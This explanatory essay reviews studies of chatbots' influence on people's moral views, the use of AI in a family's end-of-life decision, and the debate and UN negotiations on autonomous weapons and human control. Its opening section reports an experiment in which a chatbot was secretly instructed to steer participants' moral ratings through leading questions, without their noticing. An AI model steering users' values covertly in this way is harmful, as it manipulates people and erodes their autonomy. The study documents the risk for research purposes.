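For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23. The participants rated how wrong eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for a more lenient view if the rating was above 5 and a stricter one if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts once more.

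| What the chatbot did | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatted about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The shifts were larger after two weeks, and Teng and colleagues say the effect strengthened. But the differences between the last two columns were small enough to be due to chance, so the data support a lasting effect better than a growing one.

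Even the lasting effect is less certain than it looks. Very high and very low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues found no such drift over five minutes in the neutral conversations, so the immediate effect is fairly secure. But over two weeks, high ratings fell in the neutral condition too, while those the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Some of the remaining shift towards leniency might have happened without its persuasion. The participants' views on punishment changed little and inconsistently. Since nobody discussed the acts with a person, the experiment can't show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a friend with the same instructions.

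The chatbot's method matters more for the dispute about advisers. It was instructed to ask questions, offer comparisons, end each turn with a question and never tell participants to change their ratings. This is very close to the inspiration machine that Landes and colleagues recommend. Participants found it and the neutral chatbot equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the steering. A machine that only asks questions can still steer people towards the views its operator wants through its choice of questions.

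*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's influence with a crowd's. At a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, 165 people answered 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group answered on a video call with six actors, who all gave the same answer. The other two groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI, one with a sentence or two of moral reasoning and one without. In fact, a hidden experimenter was playing recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers from the actors or the supposed AI went against common moral views.

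The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the actors did, and clearly more than the AI that gave none. On the researchers' measure, where a lower score means more conformity, the score was 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with the actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3 percent in either AI group. Many people apparently agreed with the actors only in public, while those who followed the AI's reasoning seem to have accepted it, at least during the session.

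The actors gave no reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing reasons from the effect of hearing them from an AI. Still, the result casts some doubt on whether explanations will protect people from deference. One sentence about a moral principle made an unpopular answer more acceptable, and that sentence probably didn't give anyone the understanding Hills has in mind.

People are nonetheless reluctant to give AI moral authority when researchers ask them directly. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making moral decisions from enforcing rules made by others. In four experiments, people read about imaginary companies where either an AI or a human checked that the company kept to its ethical standards. They viewed the company more favourably when it used the AI. In the first experiment, they rated their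 willingness to buy its shoes at 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with a human executive. One reason seems to be that they suspected the humans of ulterior motives, a suspicion the stories encouraged by mentioning profits or bonuses.

In the fifth experiment, 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a person would produce more ethical results at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the person) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for enforcing agreed rules against forced labour and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. So people found AI more acceptable as an enforcer, but on average they leaned slightly towards the person even in that role.

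These studies used different participants and tasks, so the results don't show that anyone was inconsistent. But they suggest that reluctance to let an AI decide moral questions may do little to stop people from adopting its opinions in conversation.

### Two ways to use an AI at the bedside

Prewitt thinks it's reasonable to use AI to explore a hard personal decision, but not to let it influence the part that facts can't settle. The stroke case shows that this distinction is useful but hard to keep to.

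In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) think AI can help reduce ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgement. All three could affect this family. The son and daughter may not know that doctors can sometimes continue treatment for a fixed period and then review it, or that pain relief can continue after the ventilator is stopped. They may be confusing what they want with what their mother would want. The son may want more time because he has only just arrived, and the daughter's judgement may be affected by exhaustion after years of caring for her mother.

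An AI system could raise each of these points. It could also ask whether their mother ever talked about how someone else had died. The daughter might then remember what her mother said after visiting a paralysed friend, and the son might remember her saying something different a year later. They can check the medical points with the doctors and compare their memories. If the system then stopped working, they would still have what they had learned from it.

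Now suppose the children ask the AI what to do, and it advises withdrawing their mother's treatment. They don't know how it weighed a longer life against the loss of speech and independence. If they follow the advice only because the AI is usually right, they can't explain the decision to their mother's brother. They also can't tell whether it gave enough weight to something only they know, such as how stubbornly she recovered from her last illness.

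A system might also predict what their mother would have chosen. This is a descriptive question, so researchers could test the system on patients who can still answer for themselves. If it predicted their choices better than relatives did, the family would have a good reason to give its prediction a lot of weight, and Robbins's rule would not forbid doing so.

A list of considerations can also determine the decision without anyone noticing. If the system raises five points in favour of stopping and one in favour of continuing, it has done much the same as the chatbot in Hong Kong. To guard against this, the son and daughter could write down their own views before they consult it, then ask it for the best case for each option. They might still be swayed, but they would have a record of their original views.

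Children making a decision for their mother should give an AI's verdict special weight without understanding its reasons only if she had told them, while she was well, to follow its advice if they ever disagreed. They would then have a reason to follow it that didn't depend on how well it judges, because she would have chosen it to speak for her.

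## Should a machine ever decide to kill?

The stroke patient's children could take days over their decision, and both wanted what was best for her. Someone who attacks a target in war may have only seconds, and the person whose life is at stake is usually an enemy. Armed forces already leave much of the work of an attack to machines, so the dispute is about particular steps.

### Which steps are in dispute?

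Suppose a drone is watching a road near a front line. It *finds* a truck under some trees. It *identifies* the truck as an ammunition carrier and not a farmer's lorry. Someone or something then *selects* the truck, out of everything in view, as the one to attack. Finally, the drone *engages* it by firing.

Few people object in principle to machines that find possible targets or help identify them. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) describes the American Predator and Reaper drones, which could search for a target and follow it while a distant operator decided when to use lethal force. The dispute is mainly about machines selecting and engaging targets. An *autonomous weapon system* does both by itself once someone has activated it.

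The person who activates an autonomous weapon chooses a target description, an area and a period. They might tell it to attack armoured vehicles with a certain heat signature, within an area of ten square kilometres, during the next two hours. They don't know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly where or when.

ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from a committee that campaigns for arms control for robots, proposes "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a treaty. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that machines don't decide anything. In his view, the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so those people decided to kill. He adds that soldiers have long attacked without choosing individual targets. The Mark 46 torpedo, for example, in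 service since the 1960s, can hunt any submarine within its range.

Heller is right that a person makes a decision, but that person chooses only a kind of target and leaves open who will die. If the weapon learned to recognise fighters from thousands of pictures, nobody wrote the rule it applies, and its makers may be unable to state that rule. The moral question is whether people may leave so much to a machine.

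### The case for delegation

The best-known advocate of delegation is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects machines to behave better than soldiers in war, though not perfectly. He cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

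A machine feels no anger, fear or desire for revenge. Arkin also points out that it doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier who sees a man in a dark doorway may shoot first, but a robot can wait to see whether the man is holding a rifle or a broom, because its owners can accept losing it. It can combine information from many sensors, and it need not ignore evidence that conflicts with expectations. Arkin thinks the crew of the warship USS Vincennes may have ignored such evidence in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. Robots working beside soldiers could also record and report abuses.

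Better identification could save many lives. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50 percent of those in Afghanistan.

Two further reasons to delegate are speed and soldiers' safety. Some attacks, such as a salvo of missiles, arrive too fast for people to judge each one. Sending a machine into a dangerous building may save a soldier from injury or death. The philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser holds that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks, even for a just cause. If a machine could do the job as lawfully, a commander who sent soldiers instead would need to justify risking their lives.

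Arkin's evidence is about soldiers, though, so it can't show that machines would do better. He called his own designs very preliminary, and said the "daunting problems" that remained included telling combatants from civilians. In a later defence of his position, he said he would allow autonomous weapons only in limited circumstances, such as countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone.

He is also too quick to treat atrocities as failures of self-control. He lists motives for killing civilians that he says are all alien to AI. They include revenge and recklessness, but also forcing a population to comply and gaining a strategic advantage, which leaders can pursue calmly. A machine could carry out such a policy without sharing the motive, because it would need only a description of whom to attack.

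One reason to leave the decision to humans is that a soldier might refuse an illegal order to kill. Heller replies that soldiers seem far more likely to obey illegal orders than to refuse them, given how many civilians armies murder. Those murders show that many soldiers obey, but not how many refuse. Arkin would program the laws of war into the weapon and require special permission from two people to override them. That could stop a rogue officer, but not a government that controlled both people.

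### Heller's tired soldier

The campaign group Human Rights Watch imagines two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them. A machine might register two armed people and someone running towards it, and miss the game and the fear that a person might recognise.

Heller accepts that if the guns looked real, a human would be better able to understand the scene. He then imagines a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who hasn't slept for thirty-six hours and recently saw a friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier could easily misread the mother's face or fire by reflex. Heller objects that critics compare machines with an ideal human, who sees accurately and controls his fear, when they should compare them with a soldier like this one.

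The complaint is fair, and it weakens several objections to autonomous weapons. But Heller judges machines more leniently. His evidence that they recognise objects well includes a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78 percent accuracy and a security scanner that recognised some types of weapon with nearly 95 percent certainty. Neither result comes from a battlefield, where people try to deceive the system.

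A highly accurate system can also make many mistakes. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95 percent of armed people and 95 percent of unarmed people, and it scans a market with 10 armed people and 990 unarmed ones. It will flag nine or ten armed people and about fifty unarmed ones, so most of the people it flags will be unarmed. The 95 percent figure alone doesn't show this, and *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises the habit of treating reliability as one simple measure.

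Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that developers often build and test autonomous weapons on limited or unsuitable data. Marta Bo, another critic, adds that there are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with machine errors. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that training can't prepare soldiers for every situation either. He expects machines to outperform people first in the air and at sea. In close fighting in crowded cities, he thinks this will take decades or never happen. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where it obeys the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this.

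That is a sensible test, but Bo's point makes it hard to pass. A state can't show that its machine makes fewer mistakes than its soldiers if nobody has counted the soldiers' mistakes.

### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so deliberately, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime.

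Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame. The programmers built a system meant to choose for itself, so they neither chose nor could have predicted this attack. The officer who launched the aircraft didn't order the attack. And no one can punish the machine. This is a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine has caused harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

Sparrow thinks this gap in responsibility makes the weapon unethical, however rarely it goes wrong. He thinks people owe it even to their enemies to have someone answer for killing them, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Killing without that accountability, he says, treats the enemy like vermin. His practical objection is that courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute.

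One answer is that the officer who launches the weapon is responsible, as an officer who orders an artillery barrage would be. Bellaby agrees that people remain responsible for what such weapons do, because the weapons act within limits that people set. But he sees this as an objection to the weapons, since their operators would have to take the blame, and perhaps the punishment, for something they could neither control nor reasonably predict. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow making the same objection.

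Holding the officer responsible is less unfair if the officer knew the risk in advance. An officer who has been told that a weapon sometimes attacks people who are surrendering, and who launches it near people likely to surrender, acts recklessly. If the officer took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still failed in a way nobody foresaw, the death looks more like an accident. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. Whether a weapon fits that description depends on how predictable it is and what records it keeps.

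Heller adds that soldiers often escape responsibility too, so the responsibility gap counts against machines only if they widen it. This is a good reply to Sparrow's point about deterrence, but it is weaker against his point about respect, because existing failures to hold soldiers to account don't make further failures acceptable.

### Dignity and mercy

Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, argued that a machine without morality or mortality "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force. He thought a human being should decide afresh each time, because otherwise the victim becomes an object for mechanical targeting, with no hope that the attacker will show mercy. The philosopher Peter Asaro makes the related argument that the law requires combatants to apply compassion and judgement.

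Heller disputes Asaro's reading, because no rule of war requires a soldier to spare an enemy who is a lawful target. He also points out, against Heyns, that a bomber crew at 25,000 feet never sees its victims either. American drone operators also reduced their victims to data when they carried out "signature strikes" on groups of men whose names they didn't know, because the men's behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism. A victim of a distant missile can't tell whether a person or a program fired it, and some might prefer a machine that doesn't hate them. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) adds that the concept of dignity is vague.

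These examples show that anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity should also object to signature strikes. Heyns's supporters could accept that. The harder problem for them is that civilians who die because a crew was exhausted or prejudiced had dignity too.

Soldiers do sometimes spare an enemy out of mercy. Heller retells an episode from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, in which British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War spotted a German enjoying the spring weather in full view. They scared him away instead of killing him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller sides with the sergeant, because the German might have gone on to kill others.

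How often soldiers hold back is uncertain. Arkin cites a study from that war in which only 15 percent of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions, though 80 percent had had the chance. Historians have doubted these figures, and Heller cites a firing rate of about 90 percent for Vietnam. Arkin lists the low rate among human failings, though someone who values mercy might consider it a virtue.

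### Killing for the right reasons

Two soldiers might each kill a lawful target, one to stop an attack on a village and the other because he enjoys killing. The result is the same, but many people would still find something wrong with the second killing. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Jay Strawser argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons, so its killings are always defective in a similar way.

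Nobody makes this complaint about a bullet, because the person who fired it supplies the reasons. Heller would say the same of an autonomous weapon and the officer who deploys it. Purves and his co-authors reply that a bullet is inert, whereas such a weapon is meant to choose between targets. They have a point when the officer's reasons don't cover the particular case. An officer may have a good reason to destroy enemy tanks, but that isn't a reason to destroy one whose crew is climbing out with their hands up.

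Unlike Heyns, they don't treat their objection as decisive. They accept that if autonomous weapons could be expected to reduce civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this "might very well override" the objection.

### Proportionality and judgement without rules

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Telling civilians from combatants sometimes means recognising objects and gestures, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands. It is harder when fighters wear ordinary clothes.

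Proportionality is harder still. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attacker must therefore estimate both and judge whether the harm is excessive. Armed forces already have methods for estimating the harm, but the advantage depends on the wider battle. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage when an enemy column is heading for it, but none an hour later if the column has turned back.

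Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, thought in 2013 that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future. Heller replies that people are bad at this too, and that a cruise missile may fly for fifteen minutes while civilians move into its path. In some places, such as the open sea far from any civilian ship, military advantage rarely has to be weighed against harm to civilians. Heller's reply supports short missions in empty places better than long searches near a town, because the commander's judgement becomes more out of date the longer the weapon searches.

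Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that good judgement can't be reduced to rules. A targeting system may correctly classify an attack as lawful and still miss a reason not to carry it out, as with the German at Anzio. An experienced person can notice such a detail without looking for it, and stop. Wood and Rebera doubt that AI can do this, because if the ability could be written down as rules, people would probably have programmed it already.

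That inference is weak, because modern AI systems learn many skills that nobody has managed to write down as rules. This is why they are opaque, meaning that people can't see how they get from input to output. Whether they can learn to notice what matters morally has to be tested by experiment. Some older models did worse than lay people in the tests with buried facts, but we can infer little from that about how current models would compare with soldiers under fire.

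Wood and Rebera don't want a ban. They treat judgement as a resource that runs out with fatigue and overload. A commander should normally avoid opaque systems, but may use one if she would otherwise exhaust her judgement and start making dangerous mistakes. For example, she could hand over the whole process of shooting down incoming missiles and drones. They add that a commander who has delegated should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise she has delegated too much. That seems unwise, because it leaves her little judgement for a surprise.

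### Five deaths instead of ten

Suppose that human crews wrongly kill ten civilians in every hundred strikes and a machine wrongly kills five. Suppose also that both carry out the same kinds of strike and destroy the same number of lawful targets, and that the death counts are accurate. Over a thousand strikes, using the machine would save fifty civilians.

| Objection | Does it survive? | Cost of keeping human crews, per hundred strikes |
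|---|---|---|
| Machines can't tell who is a civilian or weigh the harm | No, for the kinds of strike tested | Five lives, with nothing gained |
| Nobody can answer for the deaths | Yes, until someone fairly can | Five lives, until then |
| Killing by machine violates dignity | Yes | Five lives, permanently |
| Machines don't act for moral reasons | Yes, but a large enough saving outweighs it | Five lives, unless that is too many |
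| Machines lack judgement that goes beyond rules | Only for mistakes the count leaves out | Five lives, set against those mistakes |

The last objection still partly holds because the count covers only civilians. A machine could kill fewer civilians than the crews and still kill more soldiers who were trying to surrender. It would also never spare anyone like the German at Anzio.

Human crews can leave more deaths unanswered for than a machine does, even if nobody answers for any of the machine's five killings. If someone answers for three of the crews' ten, seven remain. The crews leave fewer than the machine only if someone answers for more than half of theirs. This doesn't refute Sparrow, who objects to using a weapon for which nobody can *typically* answer, but it means that following his principle could increase the number of families who never learn who was responsible.

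Heyns (2017) holds that the rights to life and dignity rule out fully autonomous weapons even if they might save many lives. His position is consistent, but it means five civilians would die in every hundred strikes so that a person can make each decision. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, accepts that killing fewer civilians would make a strong case for deploying the weapons, yet still supports prohibition. The example Purves and his co-authors use cuts deaths by nine tenths, so they would have to say whether halving them is enough.

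Even accurate numbers could also mislead. Suppose crews wrongly kill two civilians per hundred strikes in open country and eighteen per hundred in cities, and half their strikes take place in each. Their average is ten. If the machine's rate of five came from trials in open country, it did worse than the crews there, and nobody knows how it would do in a city.

Averages also hide the pattern of mistakes. One crew's error may have little to do with another's, but every copy of a program has the same fault. An average of five deaths per hundred strikes could mean five deaths in every hundred strikes. It could also mean no deaths in ninety-nine sets of a hundred strikes and five hundred in the next, when the enemy changes its vehicles and the program misclassifies buses as the new ones.

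The number of civilians wrongly killed also depends on how many strikes there are. If the machine makes attacks so cheap and safe that an army launches 250 strikes instead of 100, the army will wrongly kill between twelve and thirteen civilians instead of ten. The machine's advantage disappears at 200 strikes. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a version of this argument, that by reducing casualties they make it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds that most weapons developed in the past century have had the same effect.

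A crew and a machine could also work together. If the machine is better at recognising civilians, it could check the crew's decisions and block mistaken strikes, while people still chose every target. If that arrangement wrongly killed seven civilians per hundred strikes, requiring a human decision would lead to two more deaths than letting the machine decide alone, compared with five more if the crew worked unaided. If it killed five or fewer, the requirement would lead to no extra deaths. The result would depend on how people behave when a machine is checking them, which is a separate question with its own evidence.

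### Missiles, vehicles and people

Many opponents of autonomous weapons accept automatic defences against missiles. The American Phalanx gun protects ships from missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets. There is usually nobody inside the target, so destroying it raises no question of dignity or mercy. The defenders have very little time, and the people they are protecting could die if they hesitate. Falling debris may still hurt someone, but the military advantage of stopping the missile is clear.

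Bellaby calls such defences automatic rather than autonomous, because a simple trigger sets them off without any evaluation. But he also includes a South Korean sentry gun, which can fire on a person who crosses a line. That person might be a lost farmer, and the simplicity of the mechanism doesn't make the gun less dangerous to them. So the kind of target matters more here than how sophisticated the machine is.

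*Targeting People* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that works on the harm done by weapons, argues for banning autonomous weapons that target people, but stresses that this ban would not be enough by itself. The reason for starting with people is partly practical. A tank is a military object whatever its crew are thinking, and it can't easily turn into a civilian one. But a person can stop being a lawful target within a second by surrendering or collapsing from a wound, and someone who looks like a fighter may never have been one.

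Concern for dignity does not clearly justify letting machines target objects but not people, because tanks and submarines have people inside them. If a machine violates a soldier's dignity by killing him in a field, it is hard to see why killing him inside a tank would be different. The distinction makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes. Even then it needs further limits, since an airliner is also an object, and the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook one for an attacking aircraft.

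### What each argument would ban

If Heyns is right about dignity, states should permanently ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate the weapons become. The ban should probably also cover autonomous weapons that attack crewed vehicles. It would not cover anti-missile defences, but to be consistent, states would also have to give up signature strikes.

The responsibility gap justifies a conditional ban on autonomous weapons. States could lift the ban for a weapon predictable enough that a named officer could fairly be held responsible for launching it, if investigators could reconstruct each attack afterwards. Sparrow accepts that human approval of each strike would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects the growing speed of war to lead armed forces to drop that approval.

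The argument from moral reasons supports a strong presumption against autonomous weapons, with exceptions where they would save a great many lives. Purves and his co-authors don't say how many lives would justify an exception, which anyone granting one would have to decide.

Worries about proportionality justify limits on where, when and for how long a weapon may search. A ship might use such a weapon for twenty minutes against submarines in an empty stretch of ocean, but not for a day beside a port. States should revise these limits as the evidence changes. Wood and Rebera think the most important restriction is on commanders, who should lose access to opaque weapons if they lack the judgement or technical knowledge to use them well.

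If the main danger is that autonomous weapons lead to more war because attacks become cheap and safe for the attacker, improving the weapons' accuracy won't help and could increase the danger. States would need limits on how many they build, or a rule requiring parliament to approve their use as it would approve sending troops.

Heller's argument could lead to a duty to use autonomous weapons rather than a ban on them. The law requires constant care to spare civilians, and he takes this to mean that a state must use an autonomous weapon in place of soldiers if doing so could reduce civilian deaths. Heyns himself wrote in 2013 that there could be such a duty if machines came to obey the law better than people, though by 2017 he had concluded that human rights forbid using them.

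## What do states, armed forces and AI companies now require of the human?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to every weapon, but states have argued in Geneva since 2014 about whether they need further rules. In the meantime, armed forces follow their own policies, and some AI companies set conditions on how armed forces may use their models.

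### A convention that one state can block

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Separate protocols set the rules for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol.

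The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that many others support, as the Turkish broadcaster A News explains. The advantage of consensus is that a protocol accepted by the United States, Russia and China would cover some of the armies most likely to use these weapons. But consensus gives a state that wants no new rules little reason to compromise.

In 2023 the members asked a group of governmental experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group, which met for 30 days over three years.

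### Which weapons the text covers

*Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening.

The draft would cover weapons even when a person set the target description, such as a drone that searches for armoured vehicles within limits set by an officer. It would also cover weapons that only destroy objects, despite the word "lethal". SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that most states wanted to delete that word, while a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it.

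The final version, from September 2026, defines the weapon by what it can do. A United Nations transcript records In den Bosch's explanation that the purpose the system was designed for doesn't matter. On that reading, a gun that can find and shoot targets by itself counts even if its makers expected an operator to approve each shot.

In den Bosch also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. If officers choose a particular tank formation and send a weapon against it, the weapon seems not to meet the definition. If they send it to find tanks and it selects which objects to attack, it does.

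### What a commander would have to do

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or can't comply with humanitarian law for any other reason. It also prohibits their use where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. Most of this restates existing law, but the draft would make it harder for a state to argue that an unpredictable weapon is acceptable because it usually hits the right targets.

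The draft mainly requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". An officer sending out the drone would have to act within a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses whether the attack would be lawful. She should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and use the drone only against military objects within a defined perimeter. The drone shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without a human, even by learning as it goes. Someone should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself.

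Before she launches anything, her armed forces should test the drone in realistic conditions, review whether its use would be legal, train her to understand its limits, and take measures against automation bias.

Nothing in this list requires her to approve each strike. Under the draft, she could set the limits, launch the drone and learn afterwards which vehicles it had destroyed. Requiring her to approve every strike would in effect ban autonomous use of the weapon. Some campaigners want such a ban for weapons that target people, but the experts were not drafting one.

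### When does the judgement have to happen?

Suppose the officer checks at eight o'clock that a road carries only military traffic, then launches the drone on a two-hour flight. At nine, families fleeing a nearby town start to use the road. One of the experts' main disputes at their last session, which began on 31 August 2026, was whether a judgement like hers at eight is enough.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records responses to In den Bosch's proposal that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that using the weapon would be lawful. Pakistan's delegate objected that this determination could replace control, because a state could make it in good faith and still have no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the law requires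 constant care to spare civilians, so people must reassess an attack when circumstances change and be able to act on the new judgement.

Israel thought the same words demanded too much. Its delegate said humanitarian law doesn't require a human determination for each use, and that people can also exercise judgement earlier, when they design a system, set its limits or plan a mission. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully.

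Singapore's example is convincing for incoming missiles but not for a drone that searches a road for two hours. Norway's proposal can fit both, because it explicitly doesn't require constant direct control. If the law requires a fresh judgement at nine o'clock, the officer must be able to control the drone accordingly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, similarly said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself.

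Delegates also argued about word order. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" because it feared that "human judgment and control" would suggest continuous supervision. Pakistan feared that Israel's order would let someone claim that a machine could control itself. The final text uses Israel's order.

### What states removed in September

The experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September. American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises Washington Post reporting. The meeting was closed to cameras and outside observers. Tan Jingjing (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua, drawing on the same reporting, writes that each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

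Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists much of what the final report kept and lost.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" needed | "Control and human judgment" needed |
| Weapons that can't comply with the law | Use prohibited | Restrictions kept |
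| Making or transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Paragraph removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard required | Reference removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned by name | In the draft by 1 September, then removed |

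The Post also reported that the two delegations removed a requirement for people to review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

They weren't responsible for every cut, because In den Bosch had dropped the paragraph on manufacture before the last day. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

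The loss of the reference to ethics matters because the human role now rests mainly on the need to comply with the law. That is close to a competence claim, because a state could argue that human judgement is unnecessary if a machine complies better without it. The final text therefore gives less support to Heyns's view that a person should make the decision however accurate the machine is. But it still includes measures on responsibility and accountability, and the December draft states that people can't transfer either to a machine.

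In den Bosch called the report a "monumental result" when he presented it the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate said the report was well below expectations but could still serve as the basis for a treaty.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. By then 76 states had said they supported negotiations on binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish a treaty within a year. A more widely supported proposal set a deadline of 2028.

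In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they haven't agreed. On Friday night the planned protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

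The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. They also work by consensus, so any member can block that recommendation.

Løvold, who wants binding rules, blames both Russia and the United States. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's report, says diplomats who spoke to the newspaper accused Russia of deliberately dragging out the talks but thought the American delegation was looking for a text that everyone could accept. The summary lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. China was among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to support one.

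A News reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the two-year mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity.

### Why states disagree

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers weapons with AI and that there is no convincing case for additional bans. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but says each state should decide what form that control takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, much as Arkin does.

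The United States also holds that existing law is enough, and prefers national guidelines. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, explains that American delegations have consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". They rely instead on principles from 2019, under which people can't delegate responsibility for obeying the law to machines. The United States has become warier of international rules on military AI in general. It voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, fearing that the second would lead towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

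Israel also considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate described human judgement and control as ways of obeying the law rather than legal duties in themselves. The delegate described the measures in the draft as tools that a state might use where appropriate.

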